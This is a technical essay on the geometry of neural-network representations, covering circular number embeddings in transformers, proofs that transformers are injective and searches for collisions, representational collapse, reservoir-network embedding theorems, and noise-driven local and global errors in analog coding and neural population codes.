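Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers on circles:

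*E*(*a*) = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), with *w* = 2π*k*/59

where *k* is a whole number that differs from one circle to another. In one version of the network, the attention layer gives all tokens equal weight, so it can only average the vectors for the two inputs *a* and *b*. The usual formulas for adding cosines and sines give

½(*E*(*a*) + *E*(*b*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

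The vector on the right has length 1, and its direction depends only on *a* + *b*, which is what the network needs. The factor in front depends only on *a* − *b*. It is zero when the two inputs are half a period apart, because they lie on opposite sides of the circle and cancel. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all average to the centre, even though their sums are 8, 10 and 12.

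Except at the centre, the average determines the two inputs up to their order, because every other point inside a circle is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The order doesn't affect the sum, so pairs with different sums share an average only at the centre.

Some pairs of hours on a 59-hour clock are almost half a period apart, though none are exactly half a period apart. In a network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, one of the three main circles has *k* = 17. For two inputs that are 26 apart, this circle's factor shrinks the average to 2.7% of its full length, so a little noise could hide the average's direction.

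Other circles compensate for this, because inputs that nearly cancel on one circle usually don't on another. The other two main circles have *k* = 3 and *k* = 44, and for inputs 26 apart their factors have sizes of 0.53 and 0.34. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%.

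The full network was always right. It had three main circles and three companion circles, each with double the *w* of its main circle. Doubling *w* turns half a period into a whole one, so two inputs on opposite sides of a main circle land on the same point of its companion.

### Merging on purpose in the same network

The next step in this algorithm has to merge different points. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 2 and 7 + 8 both give 3, but the average of 1 and 2 points towards half past one and the average of 7 and 8 points towards half past seven. In general, the averages for one answer lie along a line through the centre and fall on both sides of the centre, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same.

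It can do this with absolute values, which ReLUs can compute by adding the positive part of a number to the positive part of its negative. With *t* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, the relevant approximation is

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

Reversing a direction adds π to *t*, which leaves both sides unchanged. The left-hand side sends opposite points in the plane to the same value, and the right-hand side gives the cosine of the answer's angle, *w*(*a* + *b*).

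Zhong and colleagues thought that networks with ordinary attention used a different method, which multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs and so avoids the problem at the centre. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They reanalysed one of those networks and found the same disc of averages, with two principal components accounting for more than 99% of the variance for a single frequency. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks of each type supported this conclusion.

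They also trained networks that receive the two input vectors side by side instead of added together. For each frequency, these networks keep all four coordinates:

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb*, sin *wb*)

If *a* and *b* could take any value, this would be an embedding of a torus, with one angle for each input. The disc of averages is a projection of this torus to two dimensions that adds the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth. A torus can't be embedded in fewer than three dimensions, so any projection to two must send some different pairs (*a*, *b*) to the same point. The cancellation at the centre therefore comes from adding the vectors, and the task doesn't require it.

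In all these networks, though, the final scores form a circle or a ring, with one position around it for each answer. There are 3,481 pairs of inputs and only 59 answers, so 59 pairs share each answer. A network can't solve the problem if it keeps every pair separate all the way to its output.

### When is merging a defect?

Whether merging does harm depends on what the readout has to compute. Let *f*(*z*) be the required result for the value *z*. A readout can compute *f* from φ(*z*) exactly when

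φ(*a*) = φ(*b*) implies *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*)

If the condition holds, all the values sent to the same point share one result, and the readout can assign that result to the point. If *f* and φ are continuous and the range of values is compact, this readout is also continuous, by the argument used earlier to show that one-to-one maps have a continuous inverse. If the condition fails, no readout of that representation can be right for every value.

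Parity satisfies the condition even for the circle with period 2, which sends all the odd numbers to one point and all the even numbers to another. When the task was to find *a* modulo 2, Kantamneni and Tegmark's four circles raised the right answer's score by 1.12, slightly more than GPT-J's actual activation did (0.98). The circle with period 2 can't identify a number by itself, but it can help if other parts of the representation supply the rest. Zhou and colleagues found an MLP layer in GPT-2-XL that raised the scores of all the even numbers when the answer was 108, while other layers favoured numbers near 108 or numbers ending in 8.

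The boundary heads also respond similarly to some different combinations of character count and line width. Their attention depends mainly on the difference between the two, so 45 characters in a line of 50 have much the same effect as 95 in a line of 100. One head can therefore work for many widths, and the model doesn't have to learn where to break lines separately for each.

Later in Haiku, the number of characters remaining, *r*, and the length of the next token, *j*, vary along directions that are almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't. All cases with the same *r* − *j* project to the same point on the direction perpendicular to that boundary, such as 10 characters remaining with an 8-character token and 5 remaining with a 3-character token. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, and it ranked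 a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

The shape of a representation gives some indication of whether merging values is useful. If a difference between values doesn't matter to a task, it usually doesn't matter anywhere in the range. For example, *a* and *a* + 2 have the same parity for every *a*. Merging that helps with such a task therefore joins whole stretches of a curve, by folding it or wrapping it round. The crossing in a figure eight joins only one pair of values and keeps their neighbours apart, so it rarely matches what a task requires. A fold can also be harmful, as head 0's would be if the model had no other information about the end of the line.

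## Does the proof that transformers are injective settle the question?

The proof does not settle the question. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost every transformer gives different prompts different last-token states. But the proof covers finitely many prompts, whereas a crossing can occur anywhere in a continuum of values. It also doesn't guarantee any particular distance between two states, or prevent the states for one value from being thoroughly mixed with those for another. A proof for a continuous variable exists for reservoir networks, an older and simpler kind of network, with a condition on the dimension much like Whitney's.

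### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof concerns a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Let θ denote all its weights, and let *r*(*s*; θ) denote the last-layer state of the last token in prompt *s*. Two different prompts collide if they have the same state. The proof has three steps.

1. The state *r*(*s*; θ) is an analytic function of θ. The network combines additions, multiplications, exponentials, the reciprocal square roots in normalisation, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. All of these are analytic, and so is any finite combination of them.
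2. For two prompts *s* and *s*′, let *h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖². An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so one choice of θ with *h*(θ) ≠ 0 is enough. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, switch off every layer, so that the state is just the token's vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, make one attention head copy the first token that differs. Each pair therefore collides only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so all these sets together still have measure zero, and random initial weights avoid them with probability 1.
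3. A training step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the loss and η the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map is analytic and not zero everywhere. Outside a set of measure zero, the step is therefore a smooth, locally invertible change of coordinates, which can stretch a region but not flatten it. The weights that the step would carry into a collision thus have measure zero themselves, and the initial weights avoid them too. The argument can be repeated for any finite number of steps.

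The second step rules out the earlier example of a ReLU layer that sends a range of values to one point, because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. One can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to other smooth optimisers, such as Adam. It excludes some common training practices, including clipping and low-precision updates. Clipping weights, for instance, flattens regions because it sets every weight above the limit to the same number.

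### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and a mixed collection, and compared all 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The table shows the smallest distances.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
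|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 14B, 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

In von Strauss's measurements, distances grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer, and they stay roughly stable relative to the vectors' average length. The growth therefore doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

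In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave 343 billion pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, and again none collided.

### From finitely many prompts to a continuum of values

A curve can cross itself for every setting of a parameter, even if each particular pair of values collides for at most one setting. Add a parameter θ to the figure eight from earlier:

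φ_θ(*t*) = (cos *t*, sin 2*t* + θ sin *t*), with −2 < θ < 2

Two different values *a* and *b* have the same first coordinate only if *b* = −*a*. Their second coordinates then agree only if sin *a* (2 cos *a* + θ) = 0, which means θ = −2 cos *a*. So each pair *a* and −*a* collides for only one value of θ. If we fix any finite set of values and then choose θ at random, the values all map to different points with probability 1. Yet the curve crosses itself for every θ, where cos *a* = −θ/2.

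The second step of the proof fails here because a curve has uncountably many pairs of values. Each pair excludes a set of measure zero, but together these sets can cover all the parameters. We can close the gap by repeating the earlier count for random perturbations, with the network's weights in place of the matrix *A*. Specifying a pair of values still takes 2*n* numbers, and a collision still imposes *m* equations. If these equations are independent and *m* ≥ 2*n* + 1, almost every setting of the weights gives a curve or surface without crossings. In the example, adding a third coordinate θ₂ sin *t* leaves a crossing only when θ₂ = 0, which is a line in the plane of the two parameters.

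The equations are independent if small changes to the weights can move φ(*a*) − φ(*b*) in every direction. An MLP layer in a transformer adds *Wh*(*z*) to the incoming stream *x*(*z*), where *h*(*z*) lists the activations of its hidden units and *W* is a weight matrix. Changing *W* can move the output difference in any direction unless *h*(*a*) = *h*(*b*), in which case the layer leaves *x*(*a*) − *x*(*b*) unchanged. So if *x*(*z*) has no crossing and *m* ≥ 2*n* + 1, the output has no crossing for almost every *W*. The same argument works for an attention layer, which also multiplies its result by a weight matrix before adding it to the stream.

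The last token's own vector is often the same for every value, so this argument needs some layer to first bring in information that separates all the values. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) helps here by proving a counterpart of Sontag's theorem on experiments. If a unit's output is an analytic function of *n* numbers and of its own weights, then 2*n* + 1 copies with independent random weights almost surely separate every pair of values that the unit could separate with some choice of weights.

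Training would not undo such a result, because the third step of the proof applies to any set of measure zero, including the set of weights that produce a crossing.

A complete theorem would also have to specify the continuum of inputs, since a prompt of limited length can express only finitely many values. One option is to replace a token's vector with a point that moves along a smooth curve. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the network is analytic in these input vectors as well as in its weights. But only a few points on such a curve would correspond to real prompts.

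### Distinct prompts, mixed values

A value such as a date or a character count corresponds to many prompts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that prompts with the same value have nearby states. Suppose the states all lie on a line. Prompts with the value *a* land at 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, and prompts with the value *b* land at 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on. No two prompts share a state, but the two sets of states cover almost the same range. A readout would need to resolve differences of 0.001 and map each position to the right value.

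The averages are less of a problem. The difference between two averages over finitely many prompts is also an analytic function of the weights, so the averages differ for almost all weights if they differ for at least one choice of weights. But the clouds can still overlap even when their averages differ.

The theorem holds for random initial weights, so it applies even to a transformer that has learned nothing about dates or line lengths. It also has little to do with the number of dimensions, because almost any single linear readout gives different values to finitely many distinct states, such as the seven weekday averages.

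Nikolaou and colleagues show that the full prompt can be recovered from a model's states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers one token at a time by running the model on candidate tokens and keeping the one that reproduces the observed state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. They conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present. That is true of the complete prompt in exact arithmetic, but SIPIT needs the states at every position and repeated runs of the model. An attention head gets one projection of each vector and can't search through candidate prompts.

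### How far apart are the states?

On a real computer, some different prompts must produce the same state. If Llama 3.1 8B stores each of a state's 4,096 entries in 16 bits, there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or almost 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are states. This limit doesn't apply in the theorem's setting, where states are real numbers with unlimited precision.

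Von Strauss studies how much precision a given set of prompts needs. He defines the margin as the smallest distance between any two of their states. Moving every state by less than half the margin can't create a collision, but moving the two closest states to their midpoint does. Now suppose we round each of *d* coordinates to a multiple of δ. Each coordinate moves by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most δ√*d*/2. Rounding is therefore safe if

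δ < margin/√*d*

Von Strauss tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts cut from 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He ran each model normally and then rounded the stored states. He found no collisions at the models' normal precision or at 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. For this model √*d* is 64, so rounding to 4 bits is guaranteed safe only if the largest coordinate in the layer is less than about an eighth of the margin. At 8 bits, the largest coordinate can be up to twice the margin.

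The measured distances fit this rule, but the rule requires the smallest distance, and von Strauss estimated the margin from the 1st percentile of nearest-neighbour distances. The closest pairs may be much closer than that.

Nikolaou and colleagues also used 4-bit numbers but found no collisions, because they rounded the weights instead of the states. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, whose states can still take almost any value. In the three models for which they compared precisions, rounding the weights increased the smallest distance between last-layer states by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 at 4 bits and 2.4 to 5.2 at 8 bits.

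Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. The lowest of these ratios fell as the prompts got longer, which he interprets as a move towards practical non-invertibility. Much of the fall may come from the division, because two randomly chosen texts differ at nearly every position, so the divisor grows with the length of the prompt even if the distance stays the same.

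Amir and colleagues give a case in which an injective map must bring some inputs too close together. They study networks that apply a function *f* to each member of an unordered collection and add up the results. With a suitable analytic *f*, different collections have different sums. But compare two copies of *x* with the pair *x* − *h* and *x* + *h*. For small *h*, the sums differ by

*f*(*x* − *h*) + *f*(*x* + *h*) − 2*f*(*x*) ≈ *h*²*f*″(*x*)

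Moving the inputs by 0.01 therefore changes the sum by only about 0.0001 times *f*″(*x*). If *f* is a ReLU network, it is exactly linear on short intervals, so the two sums are equal there. A ReLU network therefore cannot separate all such collections, however many units it has.

### Sequences whose states converge

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved a result a year before the injectivity proof that seems to contradict it. The result compares a sequence of *n* tokens with the same sequence plus a repeat of its last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last-token states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as *n* grows. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

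A simple attention head shows how both results can be true. Suppose it gives all tokens equal weight, the first token contributes 0, and each of the *n* tokens after it contributes 1. Its output is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is different for every *n*. But the outputs for *n* and *n* + 1 differ by only

1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

or about 0.0001 when *n* is 100. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the numbers between ½ and 1 are multiples of 1/256. Both 18/19 and 19/20 round to 243/256, so the head already gives 18 and 19 tokens the same output.

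The injectivity theorem implies that the smallest distance between states is positive for any maximum prompt length. But this distance must shrink towards zero as the maximum length grows, because normalisation keeps the final states within a bounded region, and a growing number of states must cluster there, like the endless series of years described earlier.

The collision tests were unlikely to find these pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled ordinary text and code, which rarely contain two long runs of the same token that differ in length by one. Von Strauss compared only prompts of equal length, which excludes such pairs.

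Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the 1s in a string and compared its last-layer states for strings that differed by a single 1. At a length of about 50, the difference between the states was close to the limit of machine precision. When the string contained varied digits, the states converged more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

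They connect this collapse with errors by Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When they asked it to count or add up ones, its errors grew quickly as the sequence got longer, and it often answered 100 regardless of the true number. When they asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It did better when the zero came first.

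The evidence for this connection is indirect, because Barbero and colleagues didn't examine Gemini's states. Collapse would make a model confuse 100 ones with 101, but it doesn't explain why the model chooses 100 for much longer strings. They suggest that the model makes a rough estimate instead of counting. The theorem also doesn't cover the copying errors, which involve a different last digit, not an extra copy of the same one. To explain these errors, the researchers propose that information from an early token can reach the end of the prompt by many routes through the tokens in between, while information from a late token has few.

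### Reservoir networks: a proof for a continuous state

A reservoir network keeps a state vector *x* and updates it each time a new input arrives. Its internal weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only a final readout. In the common version, called an echo state network, the update is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = tanh(*Ax*ₖ + *Cu*ₖ)

where *A* is a random matrix, *C* is a random vector, and the input *u*ₖ is a single number.

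Suppose the inputs are measurements of a system that moves from state *z* to state *F*(*z*) at each step, where *F* is fixed and invertible. If *A* shrinks vectors enough, the effect of the network's initial state fades over time. The network's state then depends only on the system's current state, which determines all the earlier states and so all the earlier measurements. This gives a representation map φ(*z*) with no scatter, so the problem of mixed clouds doesn't arise.

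The theory builds on Floris Takens's theorem of 1981, which concerns a list of successive measurements. Let the system's states form a compact manifold of dimension *n*, and let ω(*z*) be the measurement in state *z*. For a generic choice of ω, the map

*z* ↦ (ω(*z*), ω(*F*(*z*)), …, ω(*F*²ⁿ(*z*)))

is an embedding. The list has 2*n* + 1 entries, the same number as in Whitney's theorem, although all of them come from a single function ω.

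Takens's theorem also has conditions on *F*. One is that only finitely many states may return to themselves within 2*n* steps. To see why, consider a system that moves halfway round a circle at each step, so that every state returns after two. By the argument used earlier for a circle and a single number, some pair of opposite points has the same measurement. The system alternates between these two points, so both produce the same list, however long it is. (The other condition concerns the derivative of *F* at the states that do return.)

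Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, extended the result to echo state networks with at least 2*n* + 1 units. They showed that a network with random weights has a probability greater than zero of embedding the system, and conjectured that this probability is 1. One suitable network passes each measurement along a chain of units, which reproduces Takens's list in rescaled form. Small changes to its weights preserve the embedding, so random weights have some chance of being close enough.

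Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, proved this for linear reservoirs, which omit the tanh. The representation map is then

φ(*z*) = *C*ω(*z*) + *AC*ω(*F*⁻¹(*z*)) + *A*²*C*ω(*F*⁻²(*z*)) + …

and, for generic ω, random *A* and *C* make it an embedding with probability 1. The reservoir needs at least 2*n* dimensions for an immersion. For an embedding, it needs more than 2*n* and also more than ℓ, the lowest common multiple of the periods of the system's repeating cycles. A two-dimensional system with cycles of 3, 4 and 5 steps would need 61 dimensions, because ℓ is 60. The second condition may be an artefact of the proof, since Takens's list needs only five entries for the same system.

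*Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2025) removes the condition on ℓ and allows nonlinear reservoirs. Hart shows that a generic update rule gives an embedding in more than 2*n* dimensions. The proof works because a suitable small change to the update rule can produce any small change in the representation map. The earlier count for transformers required the same freedom. Hart suggests that the theorem explains why random echo state networks almost always produce embeddings in practice. That doesn't follow directly, because the theorem allows any smooth rule, whereas a network with a fixed number of weights can express only some of them.

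In simulations, Hart and colleagues gave an echo state network one measurement at a time from the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables. The trained network reproduced the number of holes in the system's path and the rate at which nearby paths separate.

These theorems don't guarantee a useful margin either. In Hart and colleagues' proof, each step along a chain of units halves the signal. With seven units, enough for a three-dimensional system, the oldest measurement shrinks to at most 1/64 of its original size.

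## How close can two values come before the model confuses them?

A readout can confuse two values even if the curve that represents them never crosses itself. The risk depends on how far apart the two average activations are, relative to the scatter around them. If the distance is much smaller than the scatter, the readout can hardly tell the values apart any better with an embedding than with a crossing. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1940s because radio signals are noisy, and neuroscientists also study it because neurons are noisy.

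### The probability of a mistake

The lifted figure eight, (cos *t*, sin 2*t*, ε sin *t*), is an embedding for any non-zero ε. Its two strands are 2ε apart at *t* = π/2 and *t* = 3π/2. Suppose these two values are equally likely and the scatter adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The best a readout can do is choose the value whose average is nearer. It makes a mistake when the noise carries the activation more than halfway to the other average, a distance of ε. Only the noise along the line between the two averages matters, and its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions. The probability of a mistake is therefore

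Q(ε/σ)

where Q(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*.

| Distance between the averages (2ε) | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (a crossing) | 50% |
| 0.2σ | 46% |
| 2σ | 16% |
| 4σ | 2.3% |
| 6σ | 0.13% |
| 8σ | 0.003% |

Real scatter is usually larger in some directions than in others. If it is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ for both values, and δ is the difference between their averages, the probability becomes Q(½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)). For a given distance between the averages, the two values are therefore easier to distinguish when δ points in a direction with little scatter.

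### Local and global errors

The model can confuse a value with a neighbour on the same stretch of the curve, which is a local error, or with a distant value on another stretch, which is a global error. Some researchers call global errors "threshold errors" or "catastrophic errors".

Rare global errors can dominate the mean squared error. For the lifted figure eight with σ = 0.05 and ε = 3σ, the curve moves at a speed of √5 at *t* = π/2, so the noise causes a local error of about σ/√5, or 0.022 radians, whose square is 0.0005. A global error is about π radians. It occurs about 0.13% of the time but adds about 0.013 to the mean squared error, 27 times as much as the local errors. The two contributions are equal when the strands are about 7.8σ apart.

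Fisher information measures only local errors, because it depends only on the speed of the curve and the size of the noise. At *t* = π/2 it is 5/σ² for every ε, including zero. The Cramér–Rao lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimate is one over the Fisher information, so it stays the same as the two strands merge.

Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023), in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, used this blind spot to detect global errors. They simulated 600 neurons and estimated a stimulus from the spikes accumulated so far. For about the first 50 milliseconds, the error was well above the Cramér–Rao bound, and the errors in some estimates spanned the whole range. Once enough spikes had arrived, these large errors disappeared and the error came close to the bound.

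### Shannon's line

In *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949), Claude Shannon treated messages and signals as points in two separate spaces, and the transmitter as a map from one to the other. No two messages may share a signal, because the receiver could not tell which one the sender meant. But noise also surrounds each signal with a small region of uncertainty, so a one-to-one map is not enough to keep messages distinguishable.

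Suppose the message is a single number and the signal consists of several. Sending the same number in every coordinate maps the messages to a straight line, which makes little use of the extra dimensions. Shannon compared this with a map similar to frequency modulation, in which the messages lie on a curve that follows a quarter circle from the first coordinate axis to the second, then another to the third, and so on. With *m* axes and a radius of 1, the curve has length (*m* − 1)π/2. Shannon pointed out that it could be much longer if it wound back and forth through the inside of the unit ball.

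On a longer line, the same amount of noise covers a smaller fraction of the range of messages. But when the noise reaches a critical level, the receiver can no longer identify which part of the line the signal came from, and the message suddenly becomes badly distorted. Shannon called this the threshold effect and argued that any system that makes full use of the extra dimensions will have it.

### How much length fits in a ball

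Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013), in *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, give the benefit of length a simple form. If a value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and moves along a curve of length *L* at constant speed, the mean squared error from weak noise is about

σ²/*L*²

Doubling the length therefore halves the typical local error. The price is less room between strands. To see how much, surround the curve with a tube of radius *r*. As long as *r* is smaller than the reach, the tube does not overlap itself, and its volume is the length of the curve times the volume of a cross-section. If the curve stays inside a ball of radius *R*, the tube stays inside a ball of radius *R* + *r*, so

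*L* *V*ₘ₋₁ *r*^(*m*−1) ≤ *V*ₘ (*R* + *r*)^*m*

where *V*ₖ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *k* dimensions. When *r* is small compared with *R*, the largest possible radius of the tube is roughly proportional to *L*^(−1/(*m*−1)).

| Dimensions | Upper limit on length if *r* = 0.1*R* | Loss of clearance when the length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19*R* | 50% |
| 3 | 177*R* | 29% |
| 6 | 174,000*R* | 13% |

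These limits leave out the gaps between round tubes, so real curves have to be shorter. Normalisation puts activations on a sphere, where the curve has one fewer dimension to move in, and the exponent becomes −1/(*m* − 2). Campello and colleagues proved that collections of curves on a sphere in an even number of dimensions can come arbitrarily close to this rate, but the proof doesn't construct them.

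The curves they did construct combine circles of different frequencies, like the three-wave curve in six dimensions described earlier. One of their designs uses six such curves with frequencies of 1, 2 and 198. At low noise, its mean squared error was about one-twentieth that of an older design with about the same clearance. Each curve is closed, so the different values at its two ends would share a point. To prevent this, the researchers used only 70–80% of each curve and left a gap.

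The best curve depends on the noise. In *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction*, Buvarp, Taylor and colleagues (2022) designed curves for very noisy channels, so they used only the lowest frequencies and chose the radii of the circles so that the tube filled as much of the ball as possible. In four dimensions, the best radii were about 0.82 for the first frequency and 0.58 for the second. Opposite points on this curve are 1.63 apart, and its radius of curvature is 0.82 everywhere, so the distance between strands and the bending both limit the tube's radius to 0.82.

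By this standard, the three-wave curve has more clearance than it needs. Neighbouring counts are 0.09*R* apart, but any two points more than 45 degrees apart along the curve are at least 1.4*R* apart in space. With a scatter of 0.1*R* in every direction, a readout would often confuse neighbours but almost never distant counts. The curve's frequencies could be raised to separate neighbours better before confusion between distant counts became a problem.

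### Neurons with one preferred value

Many neurons respond most strongly to one preferred value of a stimulus and less to values further away. Narrower tuning curves make the population's response curve longer. In *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020) worked out how narrow they should be. In their model, *N* neurons have preferred values evenly spaced round a circle, and each fires at random at a rate set by its tuning curve of width *w*. The mean squared error is approximately

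*aw*/*N* + *b*e^(−*cNw*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The first term is the local error, which Fisher information predicts. The second comes from trials in which no neuron fires, so that the readout has to guess. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best width:

*w* = ln(*bcN*²/*a*)/(*cN*)

Based on Fisher information alone, the width would be proportional to 1/*N* and the error to 1/*N*². For large *N*, global errors change these to ln *N*/*N* and ln *N*/*N*². Ignoring constants, increasing the population from 64 to 2,048 neurons then divides the error by about 560 instead of 1,024. Simulations over this range confirmed the predicted scaling.

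These global errors occur because the whole curve approaches the origin as the tuning curves get narrower, not because two strands of the curve lie close together. At the origin, no neuron fires and every value looks equally likely. Kim and colleagues also considered neurons that occasionally fire without a stimulus. In that case, chance activity among neurons tuned to a distant value can outweigh the true response. A rough derivation and simulations gave the same scaling.

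The same trade-off appeared in a simulated memory network, where a bump of activity on a ring of neurons stores a value. The bump drifts slowly when the connections are broad. Narrow connections reduce the drift, but the bump occasionally collapses and forms again elsewhere. *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli* describes a similar pattern for neurons with randomly placed preferred values, where most errors are local but global errors dominate when the tuning curves are narrow.

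### Periodic signals at several scales

Grid cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Grid cells with the same spacing, or period, form a module. A module's average response is the same at places one period apart, so that response alone can't distinguish them. Modules with longer periods are needed to determine which repeat the animal is in, and modules with shorter periods then refine the estimate.

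This works only if the coarse estimate is precise enough. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2013), in *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System*, set each module's period to the typical error of the next coarser module multiplied by a safety factor. They simulated the coding of a three-dimensional position with 512 neurons in each module. With a safety factor of 6, each additional module reduced the error more than tenfold, but with a factor of 5, global errors accumulated and the third module brought no improvement.

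Such a code can work even when the neurons' noise is correlated. In recordings from rodents, Mathis and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.8 between the noise of grid cells whose grids matched in spacing and position. Adding noise correlations to the model reduced its precision, but precision still grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

Periodic codes also take longer to become accurate. In another simulation by Lenninger and colleagues, a population with several periods had more Fisher information than one with single-peaked tuning curves, but it had a larger mean squared error for about the first 30 milliseconds. Even after its average error became smaller, it still made rare errors across much of the range. The researchers suggest this is why neurons in early visual areas, which have to respond quickly, mostly have one peak.

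The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers in language models form a similar code, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If all four circles had a radius of 1, the points for 7 and 8 would be 2.40 apart, but those for 7 and 17 would be only 0.62 apart, because only the longest period separates them. With a scatter of 0.2 in every direction, the probability of confusing 7 with 17 would be 6%, compared with about one in a billion for 7 and 8. This calculation omits the linear term, which moves 7 and 17 further apart, and the different radii of the circles in a real model. It still shows how a representation can separate neighbours well and produce errors of exactly 10, although Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's errors of this size to a later step.

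### Random tuning curves

A good code doesn't require the orderly arrangement of grid cells. *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons* (Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues, 2022) studies a network in which many neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves feed into *N* neurons through random connections. The *N* neurons get irregular tuning curves with several peaks, and their joint response traces a tangled curve. A later version with the same title and main conclusions appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2025.

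In the extreme case, the bell curves are so narrow that each of *K* stimuli is mapped to an independent random point. Let *R* be the variance of a neuron's average response across stimuli and σ² the variance of its noise. The earlier calculation shows why the errors become rare so quickly. For two points a distance *d* apart, the probability of a mistake is Q(*d*/2σ), which is at most ½e^(−*d*²/8σ²). The squared distance *d*² is a sum of *N* independent terms, one for each neuron. Averaging over the random connections therefore gives a product of *N* equal factors, and the probability falls in proportion to

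(1 + *R*/2σ²)^(−*N*/2)

With *K* stimuli there are *K* − 1 wrong answers, so the total probability of an error grows only in proportion to *K*. If the noise variance is half the signal variance, as in one set of simulations, adding ten neurons makes errors at least 32 times rarer. Nearly all the remaining errors are global, because neighbouring stimuli have unrelated responses.

Broader bell curves of width *w* make the response curve smoother, so that neighbouring stimuli have similar responses. The mean squared error is then approximately

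2*w*²σ²/(*RN*) + *C*/(*w*√(2π*N*)) × (1 + *R*/2σ²)^(−*N*/2)

where *C* is a constant and the stimulus runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the local error, which shrinks as the curve gets longer and more tangled. The second is the global error, which grows because the curve then has about 1/*w* unrelated segments that might come close to one another. At the best width, the total error is roughly proportional to (1 + *R*/2σ²)^(−*N*/3). With noise variance half the signal variance, it halves for about every three neurons added. For bell-shaped tuning curves of fixed width, halving it takes twice as many neurons. Simulations agreed closely with these formulas. They also showed that making the bell curves too narrow is worse than making them too broad, because global errors increase rapidly.

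The best curves spread across many dimensions. Blanco Malerba and colleagues measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many principal components carry most of the variance. At the best width, it was about half the number of neurons, or about 50 dimensions for 100 neurons that represent one number. They suggest that this is about as high as it can go before a random curve comes close to crossing itself. By Whitney's theorem, three dimensions are enough to avoid exact crossings, so in this model noise rather than topology determines how many dimensions are useful.

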